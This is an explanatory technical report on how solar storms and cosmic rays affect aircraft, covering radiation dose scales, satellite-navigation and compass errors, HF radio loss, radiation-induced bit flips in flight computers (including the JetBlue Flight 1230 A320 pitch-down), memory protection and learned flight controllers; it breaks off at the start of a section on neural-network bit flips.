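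Cosmic rays, a fourth source of radiation, are particles that arrive constantly, mostly from outside the solar system. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2026), they give passengers about 80 microsieverts on a typical transatlantic flight. A microsievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for its effect on the human body. A coronal mass ejection can sweep some cosmic rays aside, so a geomagnetic storm may reduce radiation at flight altitude. This drop in cosmic rays is called a Forbush decrease. Sargsyan and Chilingarian (2026) report in *Continued activity of the 25th cycle* that one in January 2026 cut cosmic-ray counts on the ground by 15 to 20 per cent.

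Arrival times determine how much warning an operator gets. In November 2025, detectors on the ground registered solar particles only eight to ten minutes after the flare's X-rays peaked. Forecasters can often see a coronal mass ejection a day or more before it arrives, but the strength of the storm depends largely on the direction of the ejection's magnetic field. They learn that direction only when the ejection passes spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. *LAGO Detection of the January 2026 Forbush Decrease in Antarctica* (2026) reports solar-wind speeds approaching 1,000 kilometres per second during that month's storm. At that speed, the ejection reaches Earth about 25 minutes after passing the spacecraft. The radiation storm also disturbed the spacecraft's plasma measurements at the time.

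### Three storms compared

The G and S scales are not reliable guides to radiation at flight altitude. Dyer and colleagues have proposed a separate scale for it, from AR1 (30 microsieverts an hour at 40,000 feet) to AR5 (7,000 microsieverts an hour), and have rated three recent events on it.

| Event | Official radiation scale | Proposed flight-altitude scale | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | S2 | AR0 | G5 geomagnetic storm |
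| November 2025 | S2 | AR2 to AR3 | Many very energetic protons |
| January 2026 | S4 | AR0 | Many protons, but few very energetic ones |

The ratings diverge because the S scale counts every proton above 10 MeV, and the atmosphere stops most of them far above any aircraft. Schennetten, Matthiä and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of the Gannon Storm of May 2024*, calculate that a proton needs at least 600 MeV to reach 41,000 feet. ICAO gives a lower figure, 200 MeV, for protons whose collisions produce showers of other particles above 10 kilometres. By either figure, the 10 MeV count is a very poor measure of the radiation around an airliner.

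The January 2026 storm is the clearest example. The proton flux above 10 MeV reached 37,000 units, almost 180 times the May 2024 peak and the highest since 1991, according to SIDC's *Perspective* (2026). But the flux above 100 MeV stayed near its normal background. The coronal mass ejection reached Earth in about 25 hours. SIDC explains that the shock wave ahead of such a fast cloud keeps accelerating protons on the way, but far from the Sun it can no longer accelerate many of them to high energies.

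The reverse happened in November 2025, when the S2 rating was modest but many protons had enough energy to reach flight altitude. Specialists disagree about how severe the radiation was. Dyer and colleagues put it in ICAO's "severe" category at 43,000 feet near the north coast of Britain, while Fuller and Klein (2026) rate it "moderate" at 46,000 feet. The ICAO advisory service issued a radio warning but no radiation warning.

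The S scale is a better guide to radio disruption. Low-energy protons stop high in the atmosphere, where they disrupt long-range radio signals near the poles. In January 2026, a polar flight could therefore have lost long-range radio while receiving hardly any extra radiation.

### How a storm opens the way to lower latitudes

Earth's magnetic field deflects charged particles, and the least energetic ones can get in only near the magnetic poles. Physicists describe this protection by the cutoff rigidity, the lowest momentum per unit of charge that a particle needs to reach a given place. For a proton with kinetic energy T in MeV, the rigidity in gigavolts (GV) is

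R = √(T² + 1,876T)/1,000

A 600 MeV proton has a rigidity of about 1.2 GV. If a geomagnetic storm lowers the cutoff rigidity at a location from 1.5 to 1.0 GV, Earth's magnetic field no longer keeps that proton out. Such reductions matter most at middle latitudes. Near the magnetic poles the cutoff is already close to zero, and near the equator it is so high that few solar protons could get in even after a reduction. *Observation of the Forbush decrease on 2024 May 10* (2026) calculates that the May 2024 storm lowered the cutoff by 0.7 GV at a site where it is normally 12 GV.

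This had little effect on the dose at flight altitude. Schennetten and colleagues modelled a flight from Frankfurt to Los Angeles at 43,000 feet and separated three effects:

- Weaker magnetic shielding added 0.4 microsieverts, or 0.6 per cent.
- The Forbush decrease removed about 16 microsieverts.
- Solar particles added 25 to 32 microsieverts.

The total dose rose by 14 to 24 per cent. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers assumed that the solar particles met no magnetic shielding anywhere on the route.

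In *Enhanced Radiation Exposure of Airline Crew and Passengers*, Aryan, Bortnik and colleagues (2026) report radiation measurements from a United Airlines flight from San Francisco to Paris that took a southerly route to avoid the effects of the storm. They estimate that an Air France flight on the normal northern route had more than three times the dose rate for most of the journey.

The Air France aircraft carried no such monitor, so the researchers scaled up readings from a similar flight on a quiet day in 2019, using a correlation between radiation at flight altitude and a type of plasma wave in Earth's radiation belts. These waves can knock electrons into the atmosphere, where the electrons produce X-rays. Schennetten and colleagues' model leaves out this process, so its results do not rule out the larger figure. But the threefold increase depends on the correlation still holding in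 a storm, when activity is far stronger than normal.

In *Advances in aviation radiation mitigation were demonstrated during the Gannon storm*, Tobiska, Hogan and colleagues (2025) compare the diverted flight with a flight on the northern route on a quiet day in June 2025. Their company's monitor measured 79 microsieverts on the diverted flight and 90 on the quiet-day flight, and they conclude that the diversion worked. However, the difference is smaller than the monitor's stated uncertainty of 27 per cent, and a NASA model gave the diverted flight the higher dose, 92 microsieverts against 81. Measuring the dose on the northern route during the storm would have been a much better test.

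Radiation was also not United's only reason for the detour. Pilots had reported radio outages between Newfoundland and Greenland earlier that day.

### Delayed and flickering satellite signals

Satellite-navigation receivers calculate their position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. On the way, the signals cross the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that contains free electrons. These electrons delay the signal, and the receiver interprets the delay as extra distance:

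d = 40.3·TEC/f²

Here d is the error in metres, f is the signal's frequency in hertz, and TEC is the total electron content, the number of free electrons in a column one metre square along the signal's path. For the main civil GPS signal, L1, at 1,575.42 MHz, the error is 8.1 metres when the TEC is 50 × 10¹⁶ electrons per square metre. If a storm raises the TEC to 200 × 10¹⁶, the error becomes 32.5 metres.

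The position error may be smaller or larger than this. If all the signals arrive late by the same amount, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and the position stays correct. The position becomes wrong when the delay differs between satellites, for example when one signal crosses a dense patch of electrons and the others do not. A basic receiver subtracts a typical delay, calculated from a model that the satellites broadcast. If the model assumes a TEC of 60 × 10¹⁶ and the true value is 200 × 10¹⁶, an error of about 23 metres remains.

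A dual-frequency receiver can measure the delay itself. The newer GPS signal, L5, has a frequency of 1,176.45 MHz, so the same storm delays it by 58.2 metres. The L5 distance is therefore 25.8 metres longer than the L1 distance. Because the formula fixes the ratio between the delays, the receiver can work out both and remove them:

ρ = 2.26ρ₁ − 1.26ρ₅

In this equation ρ₁ and ρ₅ are the distances measured on L1 and L5, and ρ is the corrected distance. The correction removes nearly all the delay, but it multiplies random noise by about 2.6 if the two signals are equally noisy.

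It also cannot restore a signal that the receiver has lost. During a storm, small irregularities in the ionosphere can make a signal's strength and phase fluctuate rapidly, an effect called scintillation, much as moving air makes a star twinkle. If the signal fades too far, the receiver loses track of it and needs time to find it again. Losing L5 alone removes the dual-frequency correction, while losing several satellites can leave the receiver with no position at all. Scintillation is most common near the magnetic equator and at high latitudes, and it can occur without a major storm.

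Landing systems are especially sensitive to storms because they must guarantee that the position error is small. The US Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) uses ground stations to measure GPS errors and sends aircraft corrections and warnings. SKYbrary's *Impact of Space Weather on Aviation* (2024) reports that storms in October 2003 made WAAS unavailable for periods of 9 and 15 hours. Aircraft may still have had satellite navigation during those periods, because ordinary GPS receivers can produce a position when WAAS is unavailable.

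On 10 May 2024, according to Tobiska and colleagues, the FAA warned airlines about possible GPS outages or degraded performance. On NOAA's scale, satellite navigation may be "degraded for days" in a G5 storm and for hours in a G4 storm. Both describe possible effects and do not establish how many aircraft lost their position in May 2024, or for how long.

### False magnetic headings

An airliner's inertial units can find true north by sensing Earth's rotation. The gyros on most small drones are too noisy for this, so the drone relies on a magnetometer, an electronic compass that measures the direction of the magnetic field. A geomagnetic storm adds its own field. If the added field points at right angles to the normal horizontal field, the heading error is

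ε = arctan(ΔB/H)

where ΔB is the added field and H is the normal horizontal field.

At middle latitudes, the horizontal field H is often about 20,000 nanotesla, and a sideways disturbance of 500 nanotesla turns the compass by 1.4 degrees. Closer to the magnetic pole, H may be 10,000 nanotesla and the disturbance 2,000, which gives an error of 11 degrees. A disturbance along the normal field causes no heading error because it changes the field's strength but not its direction.

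Aryan and colleagues report that the Dst index, which measures the weakening of the horizontal field near the equator, reached −412 nanotesla in May 2024. Even if a disturbance of that size had pointed at right angles to the horizontal field at middle latitudes, the heading error would have been only 1.2 degrees. SKYbrary's statement that magnetic equipment is "not accurate" during a solar event is true but can mislead. The wiring in many drones is a bigger problem. A straight wire carrying 1 ampere produces 2,000 nanotesla at a distance of 10 centimetres, as much as the severe polar disturbance described above. Designers reduce this field by running the outgoing and return wires side by side, and they mount the magnetometer away from them.

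A small heading error still matters on a long flight without satellite positioning. At 10 metres per second, a drone covers 3 kilometres in five minutes. Over that distance, a heading error of 1.4 degrees puts it about 75 metres off course, and an error of 11 degrees about 570 metres.

### Long-range radio and the remote operator

High-frequency (HF) radio, at 3 to 30 MHz, can reach beyond the horizon because the ionosphere bends its signals back towards the ground. Aircraft use it over oceans and near the poles, where there are few ground stations. All three kinds of solar event can interrupt it:

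- **Flares.** X-rays increase the number of free electrons low in the ionosphere, where they absorb HF signals. NOAA expects an R3 flare to disrupt contact on the sunlit side for about an hour and an R5 flare to do so for several hours.
- **Radiation storms.** Protons have a similar effect near the poles, by day or night. At S4, NOAA expects blackouts there and larger navigation errors over several days.
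- **Geomagnetic storms.** These disturb the layers that return the signals to the ground. A G5 storm may make HF contact impossible in many areas for one or two days.

According to SKYbrary, solar activity on 7 September 2005 severely affected all HF communication over the United States but had no significant effect on line-of-sight VHF radio.

A small drone usually receives commands directly from a transmitter a few kilometres away. These signals never reach the ionosphere, so a geomagnetic storm should have little effect on them. Large drones often use satellite links, whose signals do cross the ionosphere and are delayed by it. This delay falls with the square of the frequency, so at 12 GHz it is about one fifty-eighth of the delay at the main GPS frequency. Satellite links near 1.5 GHz are more vulnerable to scintillation than those at 12 GHz. A radiation storm can also disrupt the satellite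 itself, whatever frequency it uses.

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its link normally follows a preset rule, such as flying home, and it needs a position and a heading to do so. If one storm degrades the link, the satellite position and the compass, the aircraft loses its operator while the information it needs to fly alone becomes less reliable. In 2014 an MQ-9 automatically turned towards the wrong base even though it had its correct position.

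### What a learned controller does with these errors

A learned inner loop that only controls attitude may not use satellite position. A learned guidance policy is more exposed to geomagnetic storms because it uses position, heading and sometimes commands from the ground to choose where to go.

If the position error grows steadily by 20 metres over ten minutes, it changes by only 0.2 metres in six seconds, the length of the input window in Giral and colleagues' transformer. The policy corrects what appears to be a small deviation from the planned track, which moves the aircraft off that track.

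Training can make this worse if the simulator represents satellite positioning error as independent random noise. Averaging 100 readings with independent errors of 3 metres reduces the error to 0.3 metres, so the policy learns to rely on long averages. But a storm can produce an offset that lasts for minutes, and averaging 100 readings that are all 20 metres too far east leaves the 20-metre error unchanged.

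A false heading can be hard to distinguish from wind. A drone flying at 10 metres per second through the air, with a crosswind of 2 metres per second, moves over the ground at an angle of about 11 degrees to its heading. A compass error of 11 degrees produces the same apparent angle. The two can be told apart when the drone turns, because the wind keeps its direction while the velocity error caused by the compass turns with the drone. A policy with memory could learn to use this difference, but only if its training included both wind and compass errors.

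Designers can prepare a policy by simulating these failures together. One training flight might include a slowly changing position offset, a heading error and the loss of the link to the operator, followed by a complete loss of satellite signals. The policy should also receive an estimate of its position uncertainty, so that it can learn to keep further from obstacles or choose a nearer landing site as the uncertainty grows.

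### Navigating without satellites

An inertial navigation system starts from a known position and adds up the accelerations and rotations that it measures. It needs no outside signal, so space weather cannot disturb its measurements by altering a radio path. But its errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer error, b, causes a position error of

½bt²

after t seconds. A constant gyro error, ω, gradually tilts the system's idea of which way is down. It then mistakes part of gravity for forward or sideways acceleration, and the position error grows roughly as

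gωt³/6

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Visual navigation compares successive camera images to estimate movement, so its error tends to grow with distance instead. Radio navigation measures distances or directions to ground stations, and its error does not build up over time.

The table compares these methods for an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second. The figures are calculated from assumed sensor errors, not measured in flight tests, so real equipment could do considerably better or worse.

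| Method and assumed error | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Small inertial sensor: accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² | 18 metres | 1.8 kilometres |
| Small inertial sensor: gyro error of 10 degrees an hour | 17 metres | 17 kilometres |
| Airliner inertial system: 1 nautical mile an hour | 31 metres | 310 metres |
| Camera: 1 per cent of distance flown | 12 metres | 120 metres |
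| Ground radio stations: 200 metres | 200 metres | 200 metres |

An airliner in cruise can therefore manage a ten-minute loss of satellite signals. A small drone with only inertial sensors has perhaps a minute before its position estimate becomes too inaccurate for flying near buildings. Those sensors also cannot be used to detect a satellite error of 20 metres that builds up over ten minutes, because their error grows much faster. A residual test against camera or radio measurements is more likely to detect it.

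Each alternative to GPS has gaps. A camera may find nothing to track over calm water or in cloud. It can correct accumulated error by recognising landmarks on a stored map, but only if the ground still looks like the map. Signals from line-of-sight radio stations stay below the ionosphere, but low-frequency radio navigation can fail for hours in a G5 storm, according to NOAA. SKYbrary warns that as countries retire ground-based aids, more aircraft will fly satellite-guided approaches with no ground-based backup. It advises crews to assess the space-weather risk before departure and decide in advance what they will do if they lose GPS during the approach.

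The return of satellite signals can cause a further problem. If a drone's estimated position has drifted by 300 metres, the first good satellite reading makes it appear to jump by that distance. A policy that was not trained on such jumps may respond with a sudden steep turn. The navigation software can avoid this by checking the new signal for several seconds and then correcting the position gradually, while the inner loop limits the bank angle.

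## Radiation-induced errors in flight computers

Space weather can also corrupt a position or any other number after the computer has received it correctly. One energetic particle can change a value in memory, stop a processor or, more rarely, destroy a component. At flight altitude, most of these errors come from neutrons, which are always present, even without a solar storm.

### From a cosmic ray to a flipped bit

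According to *Space Weather Radiation Effects on High‐Altitude/‐Latitude Aircraft* (Mertens and Tobiska, 2026), cosmic rays and energetic solar particles are the main sources of ionising radiation for aircraft. Few of these particles reach an airliner directly. A fast proton usually hits a nitrogen or oxygen nucleus high in the atmosphere and breaks it up. The fragments hit other nuclei, producing a shower of neutrons, protons, electrons and muons (short-lived particles similar to electrons but heavier). Neutrons have no electric charge, so they travel a long way through air and pass easily through an aircraft's skin.

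Most neutrons also pass through a chip without effect. Occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus, and the recoiling nucleus or its fragments do carry charge. They knock electrons loose along a very short track. Freeing each electron takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so the charge released is

Q = 44.5E

where E is the energy deposited in MeV and Q is in femtocoulombs. A static memory cell stores a bit in two small circuits that hold each other in one of two states. If one circuit collects more than a critical charge, it switches and makes the other switch too. With a critical charge of 2 femtocoulombs, 0.045 MeV is enough, and a fragment can carry several MeV. The cell still works afterwards, but it holds a 1 instead of a 0, or the reverse.

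The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. Suppose a computer stores an elevator command of 2 degrees as the whole number 200, in hundredths of a degree. Flipping the lowest bit gives 201, or 2.01 degrees, a change too small to notice, but flipping the bit worth 2,048 gives 2,248, or 22.48 degrees.

Such upsets are common. Dyer and colleagues report that in 1996 a Saab experiment recorded one every 200 flight hours in 4 megabits of memory, or about 10 an hour per gigabyte. Engineers also redesigned an autopilot that had a fault every 200 flight hours, after finding that the fault rate varied with altitude and latitude, as radiation does. Most upsets do no harm because the program overwrites the affected bit before reading it or never reads it.

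### Which errors a restart cures

Engineers call all the effects of a single particle on electronics single-event effects. A bit flip is the mildest lasting one.

| Effect | What happens | Does a restart cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-bit upset | One stored bit changes | Yes, if the computer reloads a good copy |
| Multiple-bit upset | One particle changes several bits, often in neighbouring cells | Yes, on the same condition |
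| Transient | A very short false pulse crosses a circuit | It fades without one, unless memory stores the false value |
| Functional interrupt | An upset in a chip's control circuits makes it stop or change mode | Usually, though some chips need their power switched off and on |
| Latch-up | A particle opens an unintended path for current through the chip | Only if the power goes off before the chip overheats |
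| Burnout or gate rupture | Current or a strong electric field destroys a transistor | No |

Restarting the software does not clear latch-up, because the chip stays powered and the current keeps flowing. Some circuit boards therefore detect the extra current and cut the power automatically. Dyer and colleagues know of at least three major pieces of aircraft equipment with a latch-up problem, and consider latch-up a possible cause of smoke in the cockpit. Burnout mainly threatens transistors that switch high voltages, such as those that drive an electric aircraft's motors.

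Even an error that a restart fixes can be dangerous if it happens at the wrong moment, because another computer has to take over during the restart without disturbing the aircraft.

### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún, Mexico, to Newark with 124 people on board. At 17:48 UTC it was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf between Mexico and Florida, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped and the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes records from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Early news reports gave lower totals.

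The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigators. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed about half an hour later.

The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs. ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators, and ELAC 1 takes over if it fails. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026), identified ELAC 2 as the cause from recorded flight data, and the airline's mechanics replaced the unit. According to the French notice, the pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover."

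Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus told operators to act before each affected aircraft's next flight. Its alert, *ATA 27* (2025), describes a vulnerability in one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus had introduced L104 to support a set of changes called Safety Beyond Standard. Earlier software for the same hardware was not affected, so operators were to return to the previous version, L103+.

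About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Many newer aircraft could load the old software between flights, while some older ones needed replacement computers. Regulators allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance site. On 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change, according to SIDC. In the United States, about 550 aircraft needed it, at a labour cost of $255 each, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

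The NTSB released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026. Its investigators had examined the ELACs at their manufacturer Thales's factory in France and sent other components to the companies that made them. The report lists the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment. The NTSB later added Germany's accident investigators to the investigation, with the inertial-sensor maker Northrop Grumman LITEF as their technical adviser. The investigation may therefore extend to the aircraft's sensors, but the NTSB has not explained the addition. As of August 2026, the investigation was still open and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

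### Solar radiation, a cosmic ray or something else

The Sun was quiet on 30 October, although Airbus's public statement said that "intense solar radiation" may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and its alert to operators referred to solar flares. In a December newsletter, aviation analysts at Visual Approach (2025) reported that satellite records for that day and the week before showed no burst of protons, significant flare or magnetic disturbance. SIDC also found no proton event under way. A modest solar storm would have added little radiation over the Gulf anyway, because Earth's magnetic field gives much more protection there than on northern routes.

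A particle could still be the cause, since cosmic rays arrive on quiet days too, and SIDC considers one the most plausible explanation. A rough estimate is consistent with this. If ordinary radiation causes about six upsets per gigabyte-hour, then 170 bytes of unprotected, critical data would suffer about one upset in a million flight hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day reaches that total in 17 days. The true rate depends on the memory chip and the route, but ordinary radiation would be enough to expose such a weakness in an A320 fleet.

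The case that a particle affected this flight rests on ruling out other causes. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real flight computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out everything except a single-event upset. This is useful evidence, but it depends on how complete Airbus's list of causes was, and Airbus has not published the tests. An upset also leaves little evidence, because the memory cell works normally once the computer rewrites it.

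Others doubt the radiation account altogether. Visual Approach, which admits that it has no expertise in space physics, suspects that a tentative remark by engineers had become a firm explanation by the time it reached the press office. It also points out that no A320 is known to have pitched down in the much stronger radiation of 11 and 12 November, when the aircraft still had the L104 software, but this is weak evidence against the radiation account. If L104 had flown a million hours for its one known pitch-down, and 2,500 affected aircraft were in the air for the storm's two worst hours at ten times the normal radiation, those aircraft would have accumulated the equivalent of 50,000 normal hours. The chance of a second pitch-down would then have been only about 5 per cent.

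Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. Their lawyers note that the French investigators mentioned a switchover between ELACs but not solar radiation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. However, a radiation-induced upset in one computer can cause a switchover, so the two explanations are compatible. The lawsuit also alleges that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot fault across its fleet. If the investigation confirmed such a pattern, a rare particle strike would be a less convincing explanation.

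The regulators' directives do not mention radiation. *ATA 27* (2026), which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued in July to replace its emergency directive, lists only an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor. It also lets airlines install later ELAC versions that Airbus approves. A directive has to remove an unsafe condition, and regulators can do that without determining what triggered it.

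How L104 could make the aircraft more vulnerable is also unknown. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not keep spare copies of critical data. He calls this a guess, but it is an informed one because he helped write the main standard for aviation software. Airbus has documented only that L104 is vulnerable and the previous version is not. If a particle did strike, it flipped a bit, and the software's response to that fault made the aircraft pitch down.

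Dyer and colleagues found perhaps three similar events since 2004 in NASA's voluntary reporting system, so there may have been earlier cases. Voluntary reports cannot show how often such events occur, and they cannot establish a cause without tests of the computers involved.

### The radiation storm of November 2025

Twelve days after the JetBlue flight, a solar flare and an accompanying eruption produced a ground-level enhancement, a radiation storm energetic enough to raise neutron counts at Earth's surface. *Observations of GLE 77 from the Ground, On Aircraft and Balloons* (Baird, Clewer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the strongest in nearly 25 years. The neutron count more than doubled at some sea-level stations.

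Two flights between London and New York carried radiation monitors that day, and weather services in Britain and the Netherlands launched balloons carrying University of Surrey sensors. The University of Surrey's *World-first UK space weather probes capture biggest solar radiation spike* (2025) reports that radiation at 40,000 feet briefly reached almost ten times its normal level. The team estimates that upsets could have peaked at about 60 per hour in each gigabyte of memory. This implies a normal rate of roughly six, which is close to the rate in the 1996 Saab experiment, although the memory chips were different.

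The peak dose rate is less certain than the press release suggests. The balloon from Lerwick, in Shetland, reached 40,000 feet at about noon UTC, when the storm had weakened by a factor of four. Dyer and colleagues worked back from its reading to estimate a peak there of about 80 microsieverts an hour, while their computer model gives nearly 60. The upset rate is also an estimate, based on radiation levels rather than a count of errors in flight computers.

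Pilots received no radiation advisory. ICAO's space-weather centres take turns issuing warnings, and a consortium of Australia, Canada, France and Japan was on duty that morning. At 10:49 UTC it announced that the radio disturbance from the flare had ended and that it planned no further advisories. Dyer and colleagues suggest that the centre may have relied on neutron monitors in the southern hemisphere, which recorded a smaller increase than the northern ones because the particles arrived mostly from one direction.

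An earlier exercise for the warning system assumed that radiation would build up over three hours and be equal at all places with the same magnetic shielding. In the real storm, radiation rose very quickly, differed greatly from place to place, and delivered most of its dose in the first two hours. According to Dyer and colleagues, it probably reached ICAO's "severe" level below 43,000 feet over Greenland and north-eastern America.

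### A scale based on the storm of February 1956

Dyer estimates that warnings based on low-energy protons, like NOAA's S scale, produce at least ten false alerts for every true one. In August 2026, Lei, Dyer and Ryden published their alternative, the AR1 to AR5 scale, in the *Journal of Space Weather and Space Climate*. It uses neutron counts on the ground and the flux of protons above 500 MeV, which track radiation at flight altitude much better. Lei and colleagues scaled both the human dose and the upset rate from the storm of 23 February 1956, the largest since neutron monitoring began (University of Surrey, *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation*, 2026). The table gives the values that Dyer and colleagues presented in March 2026.

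| Level | Size relative to February 1956 | Dose rate, microsieverts an hour | Upsets per gigabyte-hour | Expected about once every | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR1 | 0.3% | 30 | 13 | Year | Record the crew's dose |
| AR2 | 1% | 80 | 42 | 3 years | Strongly consider avoidance |
| AR3 | 10% | 700 | 418 | 12 years | Avoid if possible |
| AR4 | 50% | 3,500 | 2,087 | 30 years | Avoidance highly recommended |
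| AR5 | 100% | 7,000 | 4,176 | 50 to 70 years | Mandatory avoidance |

The dose rates apply at 40,000 feet in places with little magnetic shielding. A computer with 4 megabytes of memory would have one upset in about 42 hours at the normal rate of six per gigabyte-hour, and about 17 every hour at AR5. Across a fleet, many crews would get unexplained warnings at the same time, when radio and satellite navigation might also be failing. The university's summary suggests this could be a bigger operational problem than the radiation dose to the people on board.

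The upset rates are much better for comparing storms than for predicting errors in a particular computer. An earlier draft of the scale, in *The Importance Of Single Event Effects For Atmospheric Radiation Scales* by Dyer, Ryden and colleagues, put the rate at AR5 almost 70 times higher. According to the same draft, the rate in a real memory chip can be five times higher or lower than the average, so an aircraft manufacturer would need measurements of its own chips.

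Storms larger than AR5 have occurred. *Radiation doses during extreme solar energetic particle events* (Dalla, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) examines ancient events that left traces in tree rings and ice cores. Earlier work cited in the paper puts the event of about 775 CE at 30 times the peak of 1956. On that basis, it would cause about 125,000 upsets per gigabyte-hour. This is a rough upper estimate, because some of the traces may come from several smaller storms in one year. Events of this kind may happen once every few thousand years.

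### Protecting the memory

Daniels notes that radiation-resistant chips are bigger, heavier and slower than ordinary chips and need more power, so airliners do not use them. Aircraft designers accept that upsets will occur in ordinary memory and try to correct them before they affect the actuators.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each piece of data. The simplest useful version stores four data bits and three check bits in positions 1 to 7. The check bits are in positions 1, 2 and 4, and each covers a different set of positions, chosen so that the numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of the wrong bit. If checks 1 and 4 fail, bit 5 is wrong, and the memory flips it back. Computers commonly use eight check bits for every 64 data bits, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two.

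Daniels points out that this memory protection does not cover upsets inside the processor, for example in the registers that hold the numbers it is working on. If a bit in a register flips before the processor saves the result, the memory calculates check bits that match the wrong number.

Two wrong bits in the same 64-bit word are also beyond correction, and upsets accumulate in data that the computer rarely reads. Periodic rewriting, or scrubbing, deals with this by reading through the memory at regular intervals and correcting single errors before a second one arrives. If n upsets fall at random among W words, the expected number of words hit twice is about

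n²/2W

A gigabyte has 125 million such words. At 4,176 upsets an hour, the chance that two hit the same word within an hour is about 7 per cent without scrubbing. Scrubbing every minute reduces it to about 0.1 per cent. The formula assumes that each upset comes from a separate strike, but one particle can flip several neighbouring cells at once. Such multiple flips made up 2 per cent of upsets in the Saab experiment. Chip designers reduce the problem by placing the bits of each word far apart, so that neighbouring cells belong to different words.

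Without check bits, rewriting memory from a master copy still helps, but the computer may use a wrong value until the next rewrite. If memory is rewritten once a second, a controller that issues 100 commands a second could issue up to 100 wrong ones between rewrites.

Triple storage protects selected values in software. In the landing-gear system of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, the developers kept three copies of all critical data and stored one of them inverted, with 0s and 1s swapped. If one copy changed, the software restored it from the other two. Inverting a copy helps with faults that set a whole block of memory to the same value, because such a fault cannot make all three copies agree. But developers have to decide in advance which data are critical, and a value they overlook gets no protection. If the processor miscalculates a number and then stores it three times, all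 three copies are wrong. Triple storage takes little extra memory for a few dozen values, but much more for a neural network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

A watchdog timer restarts a computer that stops responding, which resolves many functional interrupts. It does not detect wrong data in a computer that still runs on time. Repeating a calculation can catch a transient, provided the inputs are still correct.

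Voting between computers covers more kinds of error than any of these, including errors inside the processor. A particle normally strikes only one computer, so two healthy ones can outvote it. Voting therefore handles radiation errors more easily than a design flaw that every computer shares. With only two channels, a comparison shows that one is wrong but not which, so both must hand control to another computer. The handover can also disturb the aircraft, as it may have done on the JetBlue flight. Voting protects only the functions that designers include in it, which is why Daniels suspects a function without a cross-check.

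In a severe storm, a second computer may suffer an upset before the first has recovered. If three computers each need a restart r times an hour and each restart takes t hours, the chance that another fails during a given restart is about 2rt. With r = 0.01 and a ten-second restart, this is about 1 in 18,000. If a storm multiplies the upset rate by 700, the chance rises to about 4 per cent. The risk is proportional to restart time, so reducing the time a computer needs to reload and check its software lowers the risk by more in a storm than on an ordinary day.

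### Flying lower or nearer the equator

An airline can also reduce the number of particles that reach the computers in the first place. As an aircraft descends, more air lies above it, and the neutron intensity falls by roughly

e^(−Δx/L)

where Δx is the extra mass of air overhead and L is about 130 grams per square centimetre for neutrons from cosmic rays. Descending from 40,000 to 30,000 feet adds about 116 grams per square centimetre, which removes some 60 per cent of the neutrons. The reduction is larger for most solar storms because their particles have less energy. The aircraft also burns more fuel at the lower altitude, and over an ocean it may not have enough to stay there.

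Changing the route can reduce radiation exposure more. On 29 September 1989, a Concorde carrying a radiation monitor flew from New York to London during a ground-level enhancement. Dyer and colleagues calculate that the peak dose rate would have been five times higher on the shortest route, which runs further north. Dalla and colleagues cite calculations for the 1956 storm in which the dose from solar particles was several orders of magnitude larger near the magnetic pole than at middle and low latitudes. Near the equator, ordinary cosmic rays contributed more to the dose than the storm did. Flights such as London to Vancouver would therefore benefit most from a southern detour, but a simultaneous geomagnetic storm can weaken the Earth's magnetic shielding there too.

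The main limitation is time, because in a storm as fast as the one in November 2025, a crew that waits for an official advisory, requests a new altitude and then descends may already have flown through the worst of it. Grounding aircraft does not protect those already over the ocean. Dyer and colleagues would like monitors on all aircraft, which would warn a crew immediately even if the centre on duty missed the storm. By early 2026 they had 30 suitable instruments, with more in production.

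Drones and air taxis usually fly low, with most of the atmosphere above them. Muons matter more at these heights than at cruising altitude because they penetrate deeper than most other particles. *Risk assessment of muon single-event effects for low-altitude aircraft* (2026) compares the muons that past solar storms would have added at 3,000 metres with a reference level. Over a low-latitude city such as Shenzhen, only the 1956 storm exceeded that level, and the study concludes that ground-level enhancements do not add to the risk of muon-induced errors there. The calculation excludes neutrons and assumes that particles arrive equally from all directions, which was not the case in November 2025. Low-flying aircraft near the poles would need a separate assessment.

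## Memory errors inside a neural network that flies an aircraft

A learned controller's behaviour depends mostly on thousands or millions of numbers in memory. If a particle flips a bit in one of them, the program still runs on time, but it computes a different function from the one engineers tested. The risk depends on how many of the network's bits could cause serious harm if flipped, and on whether the computer detects the change before the aircraft responds to it.

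### Most flips are harmless, but a few are not

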